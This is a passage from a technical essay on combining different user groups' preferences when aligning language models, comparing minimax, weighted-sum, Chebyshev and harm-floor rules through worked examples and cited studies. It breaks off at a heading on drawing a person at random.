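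The lexicographic rule prevents levelling down in the strict sense. If E's violation were exactly 12 everywhere, the rule would choose 5.5. But it still reduces the largest violation first, so even the slightest gain for E is enough to make it choose a different value.

Mixing in the average is not always reliable. With group C, giving the largest violation half the weight still produces a bluntness setting of 13.5. With group E, the largest violation hardly changes with bluntness, so the average determines the setting, which drops to 3. Group B then has a violation of 5, as it would if the trainer had not tried to protect it.

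Capping violations is the only one of these changes that gives 5.5 in both cases, and a low cap also limits exaggeration. With a cap of 3 and only groups A and B, the highest minimum B can safely claim is just under 9, which moves the setting from 5.5 to just under 6. If B claims a higher minimum, no setting keeps both groups' violations under the cap, and the rule may stop accommodating B and choose 3.

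The cap disadvantages people with sincere but unusual demands. At 5.5, C is 18.5 points from what it accepts, and the capped rule gives the trainer no reason to move closer. The trainer also needs to know roughly how far apart the honest demands are before choosing the cap. I think a cap on violations is the best of these repairs when the trainer knows this, and regret is the best when the main worry is a group like E. Some harms are too serious to cap and need firm limits instead.

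The verdicts for the two unmodified rules are as follows, with least squares as the weighted compromise.

| Condition | Worst-case compromise | Weighted compromise |
|---|---|---|
| The minority is a listed group, the worst served, well measured and possible to serve | Protects it whatever its size | Protects it in proportion to its size |
| The majority is worse off | Can take a lot from the minority to give the majority a little | Counts the minority's losses by its share |
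| A tiny group makes an extreme demand | Moves far towards it and can harm a larger minority | Barely moves |
| Groups exaggerate | Rewards the outermost groups, whatever their size | Rewards each group in proportion to its size |
| The minority is hidden inside a larger group | Offers almost no protection | Offers almost no protection |
| The minority has supplied few comparisons | May help the wrong group | Limits the error to the group's share |
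| No policy can serve the group well | Can sacrifice the others for a negligible gain | Barely moves |

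## Outcomes that no choice of weights can reach

A weighted average can miss a compromise whatever the weights are, because of what the model is able to deliver. Suppose a model can give one of three responses to a prompt, with these rewards for groups A and B:

| Response | Group A | Group B | Average, 50% weight on A | Average, 80% weight on A | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
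| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The compromise gives each group 4, so its weighted average is 4 under any weights. Each favourite gives one group 10 and the other 0, so with a weight of w on group A, the two favourites average 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these is 5 or more, so maximizing the weighted average always selects a favourite, and changing w only changes which group gets nothing. Max-min selects the compromise because its worst-off group gets 4 instead of 0. The compromise is also Pareto optimal among the three, since switching to either favourite makes one group worse off.

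### Supported and unsupported outcomes

*ParetoChat* (2026) defines a Pareto-optimal outcome as supported if some choice of weights makes it the best available, and unsupported otherwise. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions.

On a graph with A's reward on one axis and B's on the other, outcomes with the same weighted average lie on a straight line. Maximising the average means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. With equal weights, the line through the two favourites contains every point whose rewards add up to 10. The compromise's rewards add up to 8, so the line passes it before reaching the favourites.

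If the compromise were worth (6, 6), any weight on A between 40% and 60% would select it. If it were worth (5, 5), only equal weights could select it, and it would then tie with both favourites. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) classes such a point as supported but not extreme. A trainer can't rely on getting it, because the tie could be resolved in favour of any of the three outcomes.

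*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for weights to reach every Pareto-optimal outcome. The achievable set must be convex after every outcome worse than an achievable one is added to it. This is weaker than requiring the achievable set itself to be convex, because it allows dents on the low-reward side. The example fails the condition because the enlarged set contains both favourites but not their midpoint, (5, 5).

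Raising the exponent q in the family of compromises helps reach these outcomes. A group's shortfall is how far it falls below 10, the best it could get alone. The compromise has shortfalls of 6 and 6, and each group's favourite has shortfalls of 0 and 10. With equal weights, the compromise wins once q exceeds about 1.36. If the compromise were worth only 1 to each group, q would have to exceed about 6.6, and no single finite exponent is high enough for every case. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes the Chebyshev rule as the case where the exponent is infinite.

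### The Chebyshev rule

The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Bowman, minimises

the largest of λ₁(z₁ − r₁), λ₂(z₂ − r₂), …

Here rᵢ is group i's reward, λᵢ is its weight, and zᵢ is its ideal reward, the most it could get if the other groups were ignored. With equal weights, this is the minimax-regret rule.

Both ideals are 10 in the example. With equal weights, the largest weighted gap is 5 for either favourite and 3 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. It wins whenever A's weight is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Outside that range, the favourite of the group with more weight wins. Each of the three outcomes can therefore be reached by some choice of weights. But a trainer who set the weights to population shares, with 80% for A and 20% for the other group, would still pick A's favourite, because its largest weighted gap is 2 and the compromise's is 4.8.

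The same approach can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome. If each group's weight is inversely proportional to its gap at that outcome, all the weighted gaps are equal. Another outcome could then beat it only by shrinking every gap, which would make everybody better off, and Pareto optimality rules that out. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places the ideal slightly above the best attainable reward so that no gap is zero.

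This recipe assumes that the trainer already knows the outcome. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) notes that the right weights are unknown in advance, so in practice the trainer has to search for them. As with plain minimax, outcomes can also tie, and a tied outcome may miss a possible improvement for one group.

Finding the ideal point exactly also requires optimising for each group separately. A common shortcut is to use each group's best reward seen so far, but this can mislead the search. Suppose nobody has yet found B's favourite response, so B's best known reward is 4. With equal weights, the largest unweighted gap is then 4 for A's favourite and 6 for the compromise, so the rule picks A's favourite. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1, using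 the lowest and highest values seen in training, and fixes the ideal above 1. The reference point then stays constant, but the scale still depends on the rewards found in training.

The maximum also makes training harder because, as in max-min training, only the worst-served group affects each update and the direction can jump. According to Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The smooth Chebyshev rule avoids the jumps by minimising

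μ × log(exp(λ₁(z₁ − r₁)/μ) + exp(λ₂(z₂ − r₂)/μ) + …)

Under the smooth rule, every group affects the update, and groups with larger weighted gaps count for more. For m groups, the smoothed value exceeds the true maximum weighted gap by at most μ × log m. If every weight is positive, raising one group's reward without lowering another's always improves the score, so no such improvement remains at the optimum.

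The smoothing number μ has to stay small, because a large μ turns the rule back into a weighted sum. These are the scores in the example with equal weights, where lower is better:

| μ | Either favourite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.01 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 9.74 | 9.93 |

The switch comes at a μ of about 6.1. Beyond that, the compromise is out of reach again.

### When mixing removes the problem

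A model that gives each favourite half the time has an expected reward of (5, 5), which is better for both groups than the compromise. Changing the probabilities gives every other point on the line segment between the favourites. If policies can mix freely, the set of achievable expected rewards is therefore convex, and every Pareto-optimal outcome is supported. Qiu and colleagues prove this for both single responses and multi-step tasks.

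*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a developer who can randomise needs only the policies that maximise some weighted sum, because mixing those policies produces the remaining optimal trade-offs. The developer needs the full set of Pareto-optimal policies only when each policy must be deterministic and the final choice among them doesn't follow a weighted sum.

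Mixing can make an outcome reachable without making it easy to select. In the example, mixing makes the trade-off a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Under a weighted sum, equal weights make every point on the line tie, and any other weights select an end, as with the straight-line trade-off in bluntness. The Chebyshev rule selects one point for each choice of weights, such as (5, 5) for equal weights and (8, 2) for 80% on A. Qiu and colleagues prefer it partly for this reason.

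A KL penalty bends the line, which removes the ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that under this penalty, and with enough exploration, each choice of weights has one best policy, and trying all the weights covers the whole trade-off curve. But evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced outcomes. If the starting policy produces each favourite half the time and β is 1, weights of 50%, 60% and 70% on A produce A's favourite 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. A trainer testing weights in steps of ten points would find only one policy between an even split and one that almost always produces A's favourite. The paper's method estimates how fast the outcome changes with the weight, then picks weights that space the outcomes evenly.

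### When the problem comes back

Mixing isn't possible if the developer wants the same response every time, or if the system always outputs the response it rates most probable. That prompt then has only the three original outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore distinguishes the Pareto front, which contains all Pareto-optimal policies, from the smaller set that weighted sums can select.

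A deterministic policy can still approximate a lottery by varying its choice across prompts. Given two prompts like the one in the example, it could use A's favourite for the first and B's for the second, and both groups would average 5. The problem is therefore worst for a setting that applies to every prompt, such as a single default tone or system prompt.

Limited model capacity can also make the achievable set non-convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses linear networks in which several tasks share a layer. If the layer is too narrow for all the tasks, the achievable set is made of several surfaces, and weights can fail to reach a balanced outcome where the surfaces meet, however they are chosen. If the network is wide enough, there is no trade-off because it can do every task as well as possible at once.

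That result is about tasks competing for capacity in a network. When groups A and B want different replies to the same prompt, even a larger model can't satisfy both with one reply. A developer with limited model capacity could restore convexity by keeping two models and picking one at random for each conversation, but would have to store and serve both.

The third case arises when the trainer cares about each single outcome. The even lottery yields (5, 5) only on average, and every draw leaves one group with nothing. Some people would accept that as a fair procedure, but a trainer who wants every response to be tolerable has to find the lowest group reward for each response and then average those minimums.

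| Policy | Lowest of the expected rewards | Expected lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery over the favourites | 5 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | 4 | 4 |

MaxMin-RLHF works with the first column, so it would choose the lottery if there were no KL penalty. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) describes training in the other order, which combines each response's rewards into one score and then maximises the expected score. A max-min or Chebyshev rule applied that way would choose the compromise. Two trainers could therefore both report using max-min and get opposite policies, depending on whether they take the minimum before or after the expectation.

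### How curved real trade-offs are

Trying more weights cannot reveal an unsupported outcome, so measuring the shape of a trade-off requires a different search rule. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, ran such a search on coding agents. They kept the language model fixed and let an AI system rewrite the prompts, tools and control code around it. They scored each version on the share of tasks where the agent's code worked and the share where it resisted a known attack.

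The search used a separate Chebyshev problem for each of several weightings and kept the best version found for each. On one benchmark, the first two rounds left two Pareto-optimal versions, with function and security scores of (70.0, 70.0) and (56.7, 76.7). The third round produced a version scoring (70.0, 76.7), which matched or beat every other version on both scores. On a second benchmark, the search ended with two versions, scoring (75.0, 60.7) and (71.4, 64.3).

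With two objectives, an unsupported outcome requires at least three Pareto-optimal points, because if there are only two, each can win under suitable weights. A weighted sum could therefore reach every Pareto-optimal design in these results. The searches were small, with 15 new versions on the first benchmark and 24 on the second, and a larger search might have found more of the Pareto curve. Still, better designs often improved function and security together, which is the opposite of what happens in the three-response example.

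The Chebyshev rule's advantage in the same study is doubtful. The full Chebyshev system produced code that was both working and secure on 76.7% of tasks, against 70.0% for a weighted sum, but a plain Chebyshev search without the system's other two components reached only 63.3%. According to the paper's main text, the weighted-sum version also had those components, but the appendix compares that version with the plain search and concludes that the choice of rule does not explain the gain. The study used 30 tasks, so the 6.7-point lead is a difference of two tasks.

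Non-convex curves do cause trouble when researchers build them on purpose. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a city that divides resources among competing demands. In one problem, an objective earns nothing until its demand receives more than five units, so a partial allocation wastes resources. An agent trained with the smooth Chebyshev rule often made such partial allocations. This method was the most robust of four learning methods on the hardest non-convex problems, but it still missed parts of curves that had breaks in them. The four methods differ in much more than how they combine objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

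Lu and Jiang made a closer comparison for language models by training small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine methods of combining the objectives. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum sacrificed accuracy, which fell 20 percentage points from its peak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all the methods did. The smooth Chebyshev rule finished at 44% accuracy on that model, compared with about 36% for the weighted sum. However, the Chebyshev answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%.

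Unsupported outcomes probably don't explain these losses. The policies could randomise, and accuracy under the weighted sum reached about 50% before falling, so the model had already passed through better outcomes. Lu and Jiang attribute the losses to objectives that are easy to improve, which come to dominate the combined score, and to differences in how easily each model learns. These problems alone can make the smooth Chebyshev rule worth trying, even where the trade-off curve is convex.

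Results of this kind also transfer poorly between models. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) found that a fixed weighted sum balanced positive sentiment and length badly on GPT-2, while their method, PAMA, improved both. In Lu and Jiang's tests on newer models, PAMA failed to learn at all. The shape of the curve gives a developer who can randomise little reason to abandon weighted sums, but these results are a good reason to test more than one rule on the model being trained.

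## Preference sets with gaps or separate parts

The set of responses people accept can also be non-convex, regardless of what the model can deliver. Suppose group F accepts a bluntness of 0 to 2 or 28 to 30 but nothing in between, because its members want either gentle reassurance or a flat verdict and find a mixture evasive. Suppose also that group G accepts 14 to 16.

With equal weights, minimax and least squares both have two best settings, 8 and 22. At 8, the nearest setting F accepts is 2 and the nearest G accepts is 14, each 6 points away. At 22, the nearest are 28 for F and 16 for G, also 6 points away. The average of the two best settings is 15, which G accepts but which is the worst setting on the scale for F, 13 points from anything F accepts.

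The choice between 8 and 22 is also fragile. If F's upper range started at 27.9, the only minimax setting would be 21.95. If it started at 28.1, the only one would be 8. A change of 0.2 points in F's preferences, which could easily be measurement error, would move the assistant's bluntness by almost 14 points.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, study the same pattern with two people choosing a policy between 0 and 1. The first person likes the extremes and dislikes the centre, and the second has the opposite preferences. A policy's score for each person is the share of all policies that the person likes no more than that policy, and a compromise maximises the lower of the two scores. The compromises are the policies 1/4 and 3/4, which both people score at 1/2. Averaging these two policies gives the policy 1/2, which scores 0 for the first person and 1 for the second.

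These scores don't require a common unit, such as a point of bluntness, but somebody still has to decide how to measure a share of policies. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make any Pareto-optimal policy a compromise, as long as the policy is neither person's favourite.

They also prove that each person is indifferent among all the compromises, so choosing among them by coin flip harms nobody. The result requires that, at every compromise, each person prefers some nearby policy. Preferences with two peaks can violate that condition. In another example, one person always prefers lower numbers, while the other likes 1 best and 1/2 least, with a smaller peak at 0. The only compromise is 0, where the first person scores 1 and the second scores 2/3. The second person does better only above 2/3, where the first scores less than 1/3.

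The "multimatum" is a bargaining procedure that reaches a compromise without an arbitrator who knows what either person wants. The first person offers a set of policies. The second either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick. In the example with two compromises, the person who likes extremes can offer 0 to 1/4 and 3/4 to 1, and the other picks 1/4 or 3/4. If the first person offered only 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1, the other could reply with 0.3 to 0.7, which is equally large, and the first person would end up with a worse result, 0.3 or 0.7. The procedure works only for two parties.

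### What stops working

The settings 2 and 28 are equally far from 15, so F's set has no single point nearest to 15. A result from the 1930s shows that, with ordinary distance and finitely many dimensions, this happens for every closed set that isn't convex: some point has more than one nearest point in the set.

The result of projection therefore depends on the starting point. Averaging the projections from 14.9 gives 8.45 and then 8, while starting from 15.1 gives 21.55 and then 22. These two results are equally good because the example is symmetric. If F's upper range started at 24, the best setting would be 20, with violations of 4. A trainer who started at 0 would still stop at 8, with violations of 6, because every small step away from 8 makes one group worse off. With convex sets, a setting that no small step improves is the best overall.

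The minimax theorem can also fail. It happens to hold for F and G, but not if we replace G with two groups that have convex sets, H, which accepts 0 to 10, and J, which accepts 20 to 30.

| Setting | F's violation | H's violation | J's violation | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6.33 | 9 |
| 15 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 7.67 | 13 |
| 22 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

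The minimax settings are 11 and 19, with a largest violation of 9. An adversary who picks the group weights after seeing the setting can therefore always get a weighted average violation of at least 9, but one who picks them first can get at most 6. This is because each group's violation averages 6 across settings 8 and 22, so under any weights at least one of those settings has a weighted average of 6 or less. The adversary's best weights are a third each, and the trainer would not respond to them by choosing 11, because 8 has a lower average. Methods that search for the minimax point by adjusting group weights are not guaranteed to find it in this situation.

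The proof for Xiong and Singh's projection algorithm uses convexity in one step, which requires every acceptable reward vector to lie at least as far in each round's training direction as the nearest acceptable vector does. If one lay less far, convexity would make every vector on the segment between it and the nearest one acceptable. Moving a short way along that segment from the nearest vector would then reach an acceptable vector that is even closer, which is impossible.

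Suppose instead that a group wants a reward of at least 0.8 for warmth or at least 0.8 for directness. From (0.5, 0.5), one of the two nearest acceptable vectors is (0.8, 0.5), and the direction toward it increases only warmth. But (0, 1) is also acceptable, and it has no warmth. The group would accept either an always-warm policy or an always-blunt one, but not an equal average of their rewards.

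Xiong and Singh rule out such sets by requiring the exponent p in the target set's formula to be at most 1. With p = 2, equal weights and a threshold of 0.7, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both pass with a score of 0.71, but their midpoint fails with 0.5. This restriction suits a trainer who wants balance, but it prevents the method from representing a group that wants one thing or the other but not a blend.

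### Sets learned from comparisons

A reward model defines a set of acceptable responses once somebody picks a threshold. If the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, that set is convex, because a point midway between two responses scores midway between them. A neural network offers no such assurance. Two hidden units are enough to produce a gap:

score = max(0, x − 15) + max(0, 15 − x)

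This is the distance from 15, so the settings that score at least 13 are 0 to 2 and 28 to 30, which is group F's set. A designer can guarantee convex sets by restricting the signs of the network's weights so that the score is concave, meaning that its graph never goes below the straight line between any two of its points. Ordinary reward models don't have this restriction.

Text adds a more basic difficulty because two replies, such as "take the tablet" and "don't take the tablet", have no natural midpoint. A trainer can average the lists of numbers that represent the two replies inside a network, but the result may not correspond to any text. A set of replies can also be convex in one network's representation but not in another's.

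Two policies can be averaged by averaging the probabilities they assign to each response. If a group judges a policy by its expected reward, the policies it accepts therefore form a convex set, even when the responses it accepts do not. Gaps in the set of accepted responses matter most when the trainer must choose a single response or setting.

Xiong and Singh's experiments can't show how often real groups have gaps in what they accept, since their formula makes every target set convex. A developer could test for gaps directly with fairly little effort. They could take pairs of replies that a group accepts, ask a model to write replies in between, and have the same people judge them. Frequent rejections would suggest gaps, although they could also mean that the model wrote the intermediate replies badly.

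### Averaging model weights

Rewarded soups, a method from Ramé and colleagues, fine-tunes copies of one model on different rewards and averages their parameters. It works well when fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the model's raw scores for each next word change roughly in proportion to them. Averaging the parameters then averages those scores, so the averaged model approximates, with little compute, the weighted product of probabilities that Xiong and Singh use to combine policies.

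Averaging two networks can also produce one that is far worse than either. Swapping the units in the two-unit network above doesn't change the score it gives any setting. But if we average the parameters of the original and swapped networks, x − 15 and 15 − x cancel in each unit, and the resulting network scores every setting 0. Copies of a single pretrained model usually avoid this problem because their units start out with the same roles, but it becomes more likely as training makes the copies more different.

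Even a successful average can produce replies that nobody in group F wants. Suppose the bluntness of one copy's replies follows a bell curve centered on 2, and that of another's follows an equally wide curve centered on 28. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives a bell curve centered on 15. Picking one of the copies at random for each conversation would keep the replies near 2 or 28.

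Xiong and Singh compared parameter averaging with combining probabilities on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the distance to the target set (lower is better), averaged over five weightings of the objectives.

| Objectives | Averaging parameters | Combining probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.715 | 0.585 |
| Harmless and humorous | 0.635 | 0.550 |

Averaging parameters did worse in seven of the ten cases. Most of the difference in the first row comes from one weighting, where the distances were 0.666 and 0.079. The projection method came closer to the target than parameter averaging in all ten cases, but this is little evidence about averaging itself, because the projection method adjusts its weights to approach the target while a soup keeps them fixed. None of these figures compares a soup with the models merged to make it. Merging is a reasonable first try when the rewards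 hardly conflict, as in the summary task where Bone Soups did well, provided the developer tests the merged model as well as the original models.

### Gaps, holes and continuous rules

The jump between 8 and 22 raises the question of whether some other rule could avoid jumps. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, ask for a rule with three properties:

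1. It is continuous, so a small enough change in people's preferences makes only a small change in the result.
2. It is anonymous, so swapping two people's preferences changes nothing.
3. It is unanimous, so if everyone has the same preference, that preference is the result.

They prove that such a rule exists for every number of people exactly when the space of possible preferences is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. The exact statement, given in Lauwers's *Topological social choice* (1999), covers a broad class of spaces that are in one piece. Averaging works on convex sets, which are all contractible. A circle is not contractible because it has a hole.

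Times of day form a circle. If one person wants a daily summary at 11 p.m. and another wants it at 1 a.m., averaging 23 and 1 gives noon, though midnight would suit both far better. If the first person's choice moves from 11:59 p.m. to 12:01 a.m., the average jumps from about half past noon to about half past midnight. Lauwers describes the same failure with angles. Taking the midpoint of the shorter arc fixes this case but jumps when the two times are twelve hours apart. Another rule in the survey leans towards the first person as the two preferences move apart. It is continuous and unanimous but not anonymous.

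No rule for combining two people's preferred times of day can be continuous, treat both people alike (anonymity), and choose their shared preference whenever they agree (unanimity). Suppose such a rule existed, and both people moved their preferred times forward together through a full day. By unanimity, the result would go round the clock once. By continuity, it would go round the same total number of times if the first person moved through the day alone and the second then did the same. By anonymity, each of these two trips would take the result round the same whole number of times, so the total would be even, which contradicts the total of one that unanimity requires.

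In *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, Weinberger (2002) shows that contractibility is necessary even for one fixed number of people if the space is of a finite kind. Some infinite spaces with holes do allow such rules. According to *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017), the original proof still works if anonymity and unanimity hold only up to a continuous deformation.

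In *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, Fang (2026) states the theorem for spaces in several parts, where a rule exists if every part is contractible. Suppose each member of group F names a favourite setting, either from 0 to 2 or from 28 to 30. A rule can average the favourites in whichever range has more people, using the lower range for ties. A small change in anyone's favourite can't move it across the gap, so it never changes which range the rule uses.

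The 14-point jump therefore comes from the minimax rule, and other rules can avoid it in this example. One is to always take the compromise on the lower side, but if F's upper range started at 24, this would leave both groups with violations of 6 instead of 4.

Sets of ordinary rankings can also have holes. Fang shows that the rankings of three options form a circle when we include ties but leave out complete indifference. The six strict rankings are arcs, joined at the rankings with one tie. If the options lie on a line and nobody ranks the middle one last, the preferences are called single-peaked. They cover only part of the circle, and that part is contractible. With bluntness settings of 1, 15 and 29, group F likes 1 and 29 equally and ranks 15 last, so its ranking is in the part of the circle that single-peaked preferences leave out.

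For finite rankings, Fang replaces continuity with a related condition. If people turn some strict preferences into ties, the group's ranking may change only by turning strict preferences into ties. The Borda count with a fixed tie-breaking order violates this condition. In Fang's example, a voter who reports a true tie between a and b helps send b and c to a final vote. The voter would rather send a and b, and can do so by pretending to prefer a. For single-peaked rankings of three options, a median rule satisfies the condition, but it is still unknown whether one always exists for more than three.

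Lauwers calls the continuity requirement controversial. With a short list of clearly different options, it may rule nothing out, because no option is a small change from another. It matters when preferences come from noisy measurements on a scale. But of the three conditions, continuity is probably the easiest for a trainer to give up, because a rare jump in the result is less objectionable than ignoring a unanimous preference or giving one person more influence than another.

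### Statements with no middle ground, or several

People often express demands as statements instead of points on a scale. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, study statements of the form "I prefer a to b", where the options are lists of features. They assume that each person compares options by the most important feature or group of features, moving to the next only if there is a tie. When people's statements conflict, a middle ground is a set of statements that meets these conditions:

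1. The set is consistent and has some content.
2. Each statement in it follows from what at least one person said.
3. Each is compatible with every single statement that anyone made.
4. No stronger set meets the first three conditions.

George and Ozaki's proof that there can be several middle grounds can be applied to an assistant's replies. Suppose one person prefers a reply that is only warm to one that is only brief, and a reply that only cites sources to one that only gives examples. A second person has the opposite preferences. The first person's statements imply that a warm reply with sources beats a brief reply with examples. This doesn't contradict either of the second person's statements taken alone, so it can belong to a middle ground. By the same reasoning, the opposite claim can belong to another. George and Ozaki prove that two different middle grounds always contradict each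 other, so they can't be blended, just as 8 and 22 can't.

Calling either result "middle ground" is generous, because the second person's two statements together imply the opposite of the first claim. A stricter definition would protect that person better, but it would leave more disputes with no middle ground.

Some disputes have no compromise even under the lenient definition. Suppose replies can be warm, brief, both or neither. One person says that a reply that is only warm is at least as good as one that is both, and another says the same of a reply that is only brief. In George and Ozaki's framework, the first person must then care only about warmth and the second only about brevity. The first person's statement implies, for example, that a reply that is only warm is better than one that is neither. This conflicts with the view of the second person, who is indifferent between those two,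 and so does everything else the first statement implies.

When people compare options one feature at a time, a computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists, because it needs to test only two candidate statements per feature. Finding all the middle grounds with George and Ozaki's algorithm still takes exponential time. If people can also combine features, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

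### Repairs

The first check is whether a missing feature causes the gap. Perhaps members of group F want a bluntness of 0 to 2 for personal questions and 28 to 30 for technical ones. F's set is then convex for each type of question. If G still wants 14 to 16 for both, the compromise is 8 for personal questions and 22 for technical ones. The violations are still 6, but there is no longer a tie to break.

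A new feature helps only if the model can vary it independently. For example, adding the distance from 15 as a second coordinate makes F's set convex, since F accepts any point where that coordinate is at least 13. But the midpoint of F's two ranges then has a bluntness of 15 and a distance from 15 of 13, and no real setting has both. The gap is now in what the model can do instead of in what people accept.

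A second repair is to run a local search from many starting points and keep the best result. When F's upper range starts at 24, averaging projections reaches the better compromise, 20, from any start above 13, which covers about 57% of the scale. Five random starts would all miss it only 1.5% of the time. The chance of success per start falls quickly as dimensions are added. If ten traits each had this pattern, only about one random start in 290 would find the best setting for all ten.

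Splitting the set into convex parts is more reliable when the parts are known. For F and G, the trainer solves one problem with F accepting only 0 to 2 and another with F accepting only 28 to 30, then compares the answers. Each problem is convex, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point. But the number of problems grows quickly with the number of groups. Ten groups with two parts each produce 1,024 problems, and twenty produce about a million.

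Engineers face the same choice when they design roads. *The method of cyclic intrepid projections* (Bauschke, Iorio and Koch, 2013) considers a rule that a road must slope up or down by some minimum amount so that water drains off it. The permitted slopes have a gap around zero, much like group F's set. Projections can still be calculated, but the paper's convergence proof no longer applies.

They generated 87 random road problems and compared their projection method with Gurobi, a commercial solver that handles either-or choices systematically instead of trying every combination. On the non-convex versions, the projection method was fastest but least robust when it took the constraints in a fixed order. Taking them in random order was slower but more robust, and Gurobi was the slowest and most robust. For a trainer, this favours splitting the preference set into its parts when they are few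 and the decision matters, and using many random starts when the parts are unknown or too numerous to list.

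## Limits on harm, lotteries and separate policies

Maximising the average can neglect a small group, while the worst-case rule can let a small group determine the outcome for everyone else. A trainer who wants to avoid both results can maximise the average while guaranteeing each group a minimum, choose at random whose preferences to follow, or give different groups different policies.

### A floor for every group

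Under a harm limit, the trainer sets a minimum welfare for each group, then picks the policy with the highest average welfare among those that meet every minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply this to language models. Their policy maximises a target population's reward while staying close to the starting policy and giving one protected group at least a fixed reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimums for objectives instead of groups. A fixed minimum requires a reward scale with a zero point, which preference comparisons don't determine.

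In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues supply one by measuring welfare against a coin flip. Their model repeatedly chooses between two responses, and a person's welfare is the average amount by which its choices beat random ones for that person. They assume that utility is linear in fixed features: multiply the amount of each feature in a response by how much the person values it, and add up the results. A model's effect on everybody then comes down to one list of numbers, its impact. This is the average, over the choices it faces, of

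(probability of picking the first response − ½) × (first response's features − second's)

To get a person's welfare, multiply each entry of the impact by how much that person values the feature, and add up.

Suppose a model faces two equally common choices. One is between a warm and a blunt reply, which differ by 2 points of warmth, and the other is between a detailed and a brief reply, which differ by 2 points of detail. If the model picks the warm reply with probability p and the detailed one with probability r, its impact is (p − ½, r − ½). The possible impacts fill a square. With more kinds of choice, they fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Finding the best point that meets a set of floors is a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

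Suppose group A, 80% of users, values a point of warmth at 2 and a point of detail at 1. Group B, the other 20%, values a point of warmth at −4 and a point of detail at 1. The best policy always picks a detailed reply, and the floor determines how often that reply is also warm.

| Floor for both groups | Warm replies | A's welfare | B's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
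| −0.5 | 75% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy gives both groups more than 0.5, so the last row is the max-min policy. Max-min is a special case of a harm limit, in which every group has the same floor and the trainer sets it as high as possible. Plain max-min can accept a policy even when another would help one group without hurting any other. Maximising the average among the policies that meet the floor prevents this.

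A floor works like extra weight for whoever would otherwise fall below it. Here it raises B's weight from 0.2 to 0.4. With that weight, the average no longer depends on how often the model is warm, so the floor alone determines how often it is. Raising the floor by one point lowers average welfare by 0.2 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in general, each extra point of floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

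A floor of zero is attractive because a policy can always meet it by flipping a coin, which leaves everybody at exactly zero. The floor also requires no comparison between people, since doubling all of B's utilities doesn't change whether B is better off than under a coin flip. (Averaging utilities across people still requires a common unit.) But a coin flip can be a low standard. If both responses to a prompt insult group B, a model that picks the milder insult gives B positive welfare.

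Floors also reward lying. If B pretends not to care about detail, the trainer has to cut the share of warm replies from 62.5% to 50% to keep B's apparent welfare at zero, and B's true welfare rises from 0 to 0.5.

A softer version lets some people lose if others gain enough. Suppose a group must accept any loss no larger than the gain in average welfare, both measured relative to the coin flip. The model can then be warm 81% of the time, which puts B at −0.75 and the average at 0.75. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this public spirit, and let the designer choose how much gain justifies a loss.

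One study tested harm limits on Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators compared language-model responses. It fitted separate preferences for each of 2,387 annotators, using 15 features. Maximising average welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would, and so did pooled training. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of annotators accounted for most of the loss, and dropping one of them would have made nearly everyone else better off. A floor limits the problem of a tiny group with extreme demands, because the trainer stops making concessions once that group reaches its floor, but it doesn't eliminate the problem.

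### Drawing a person at random

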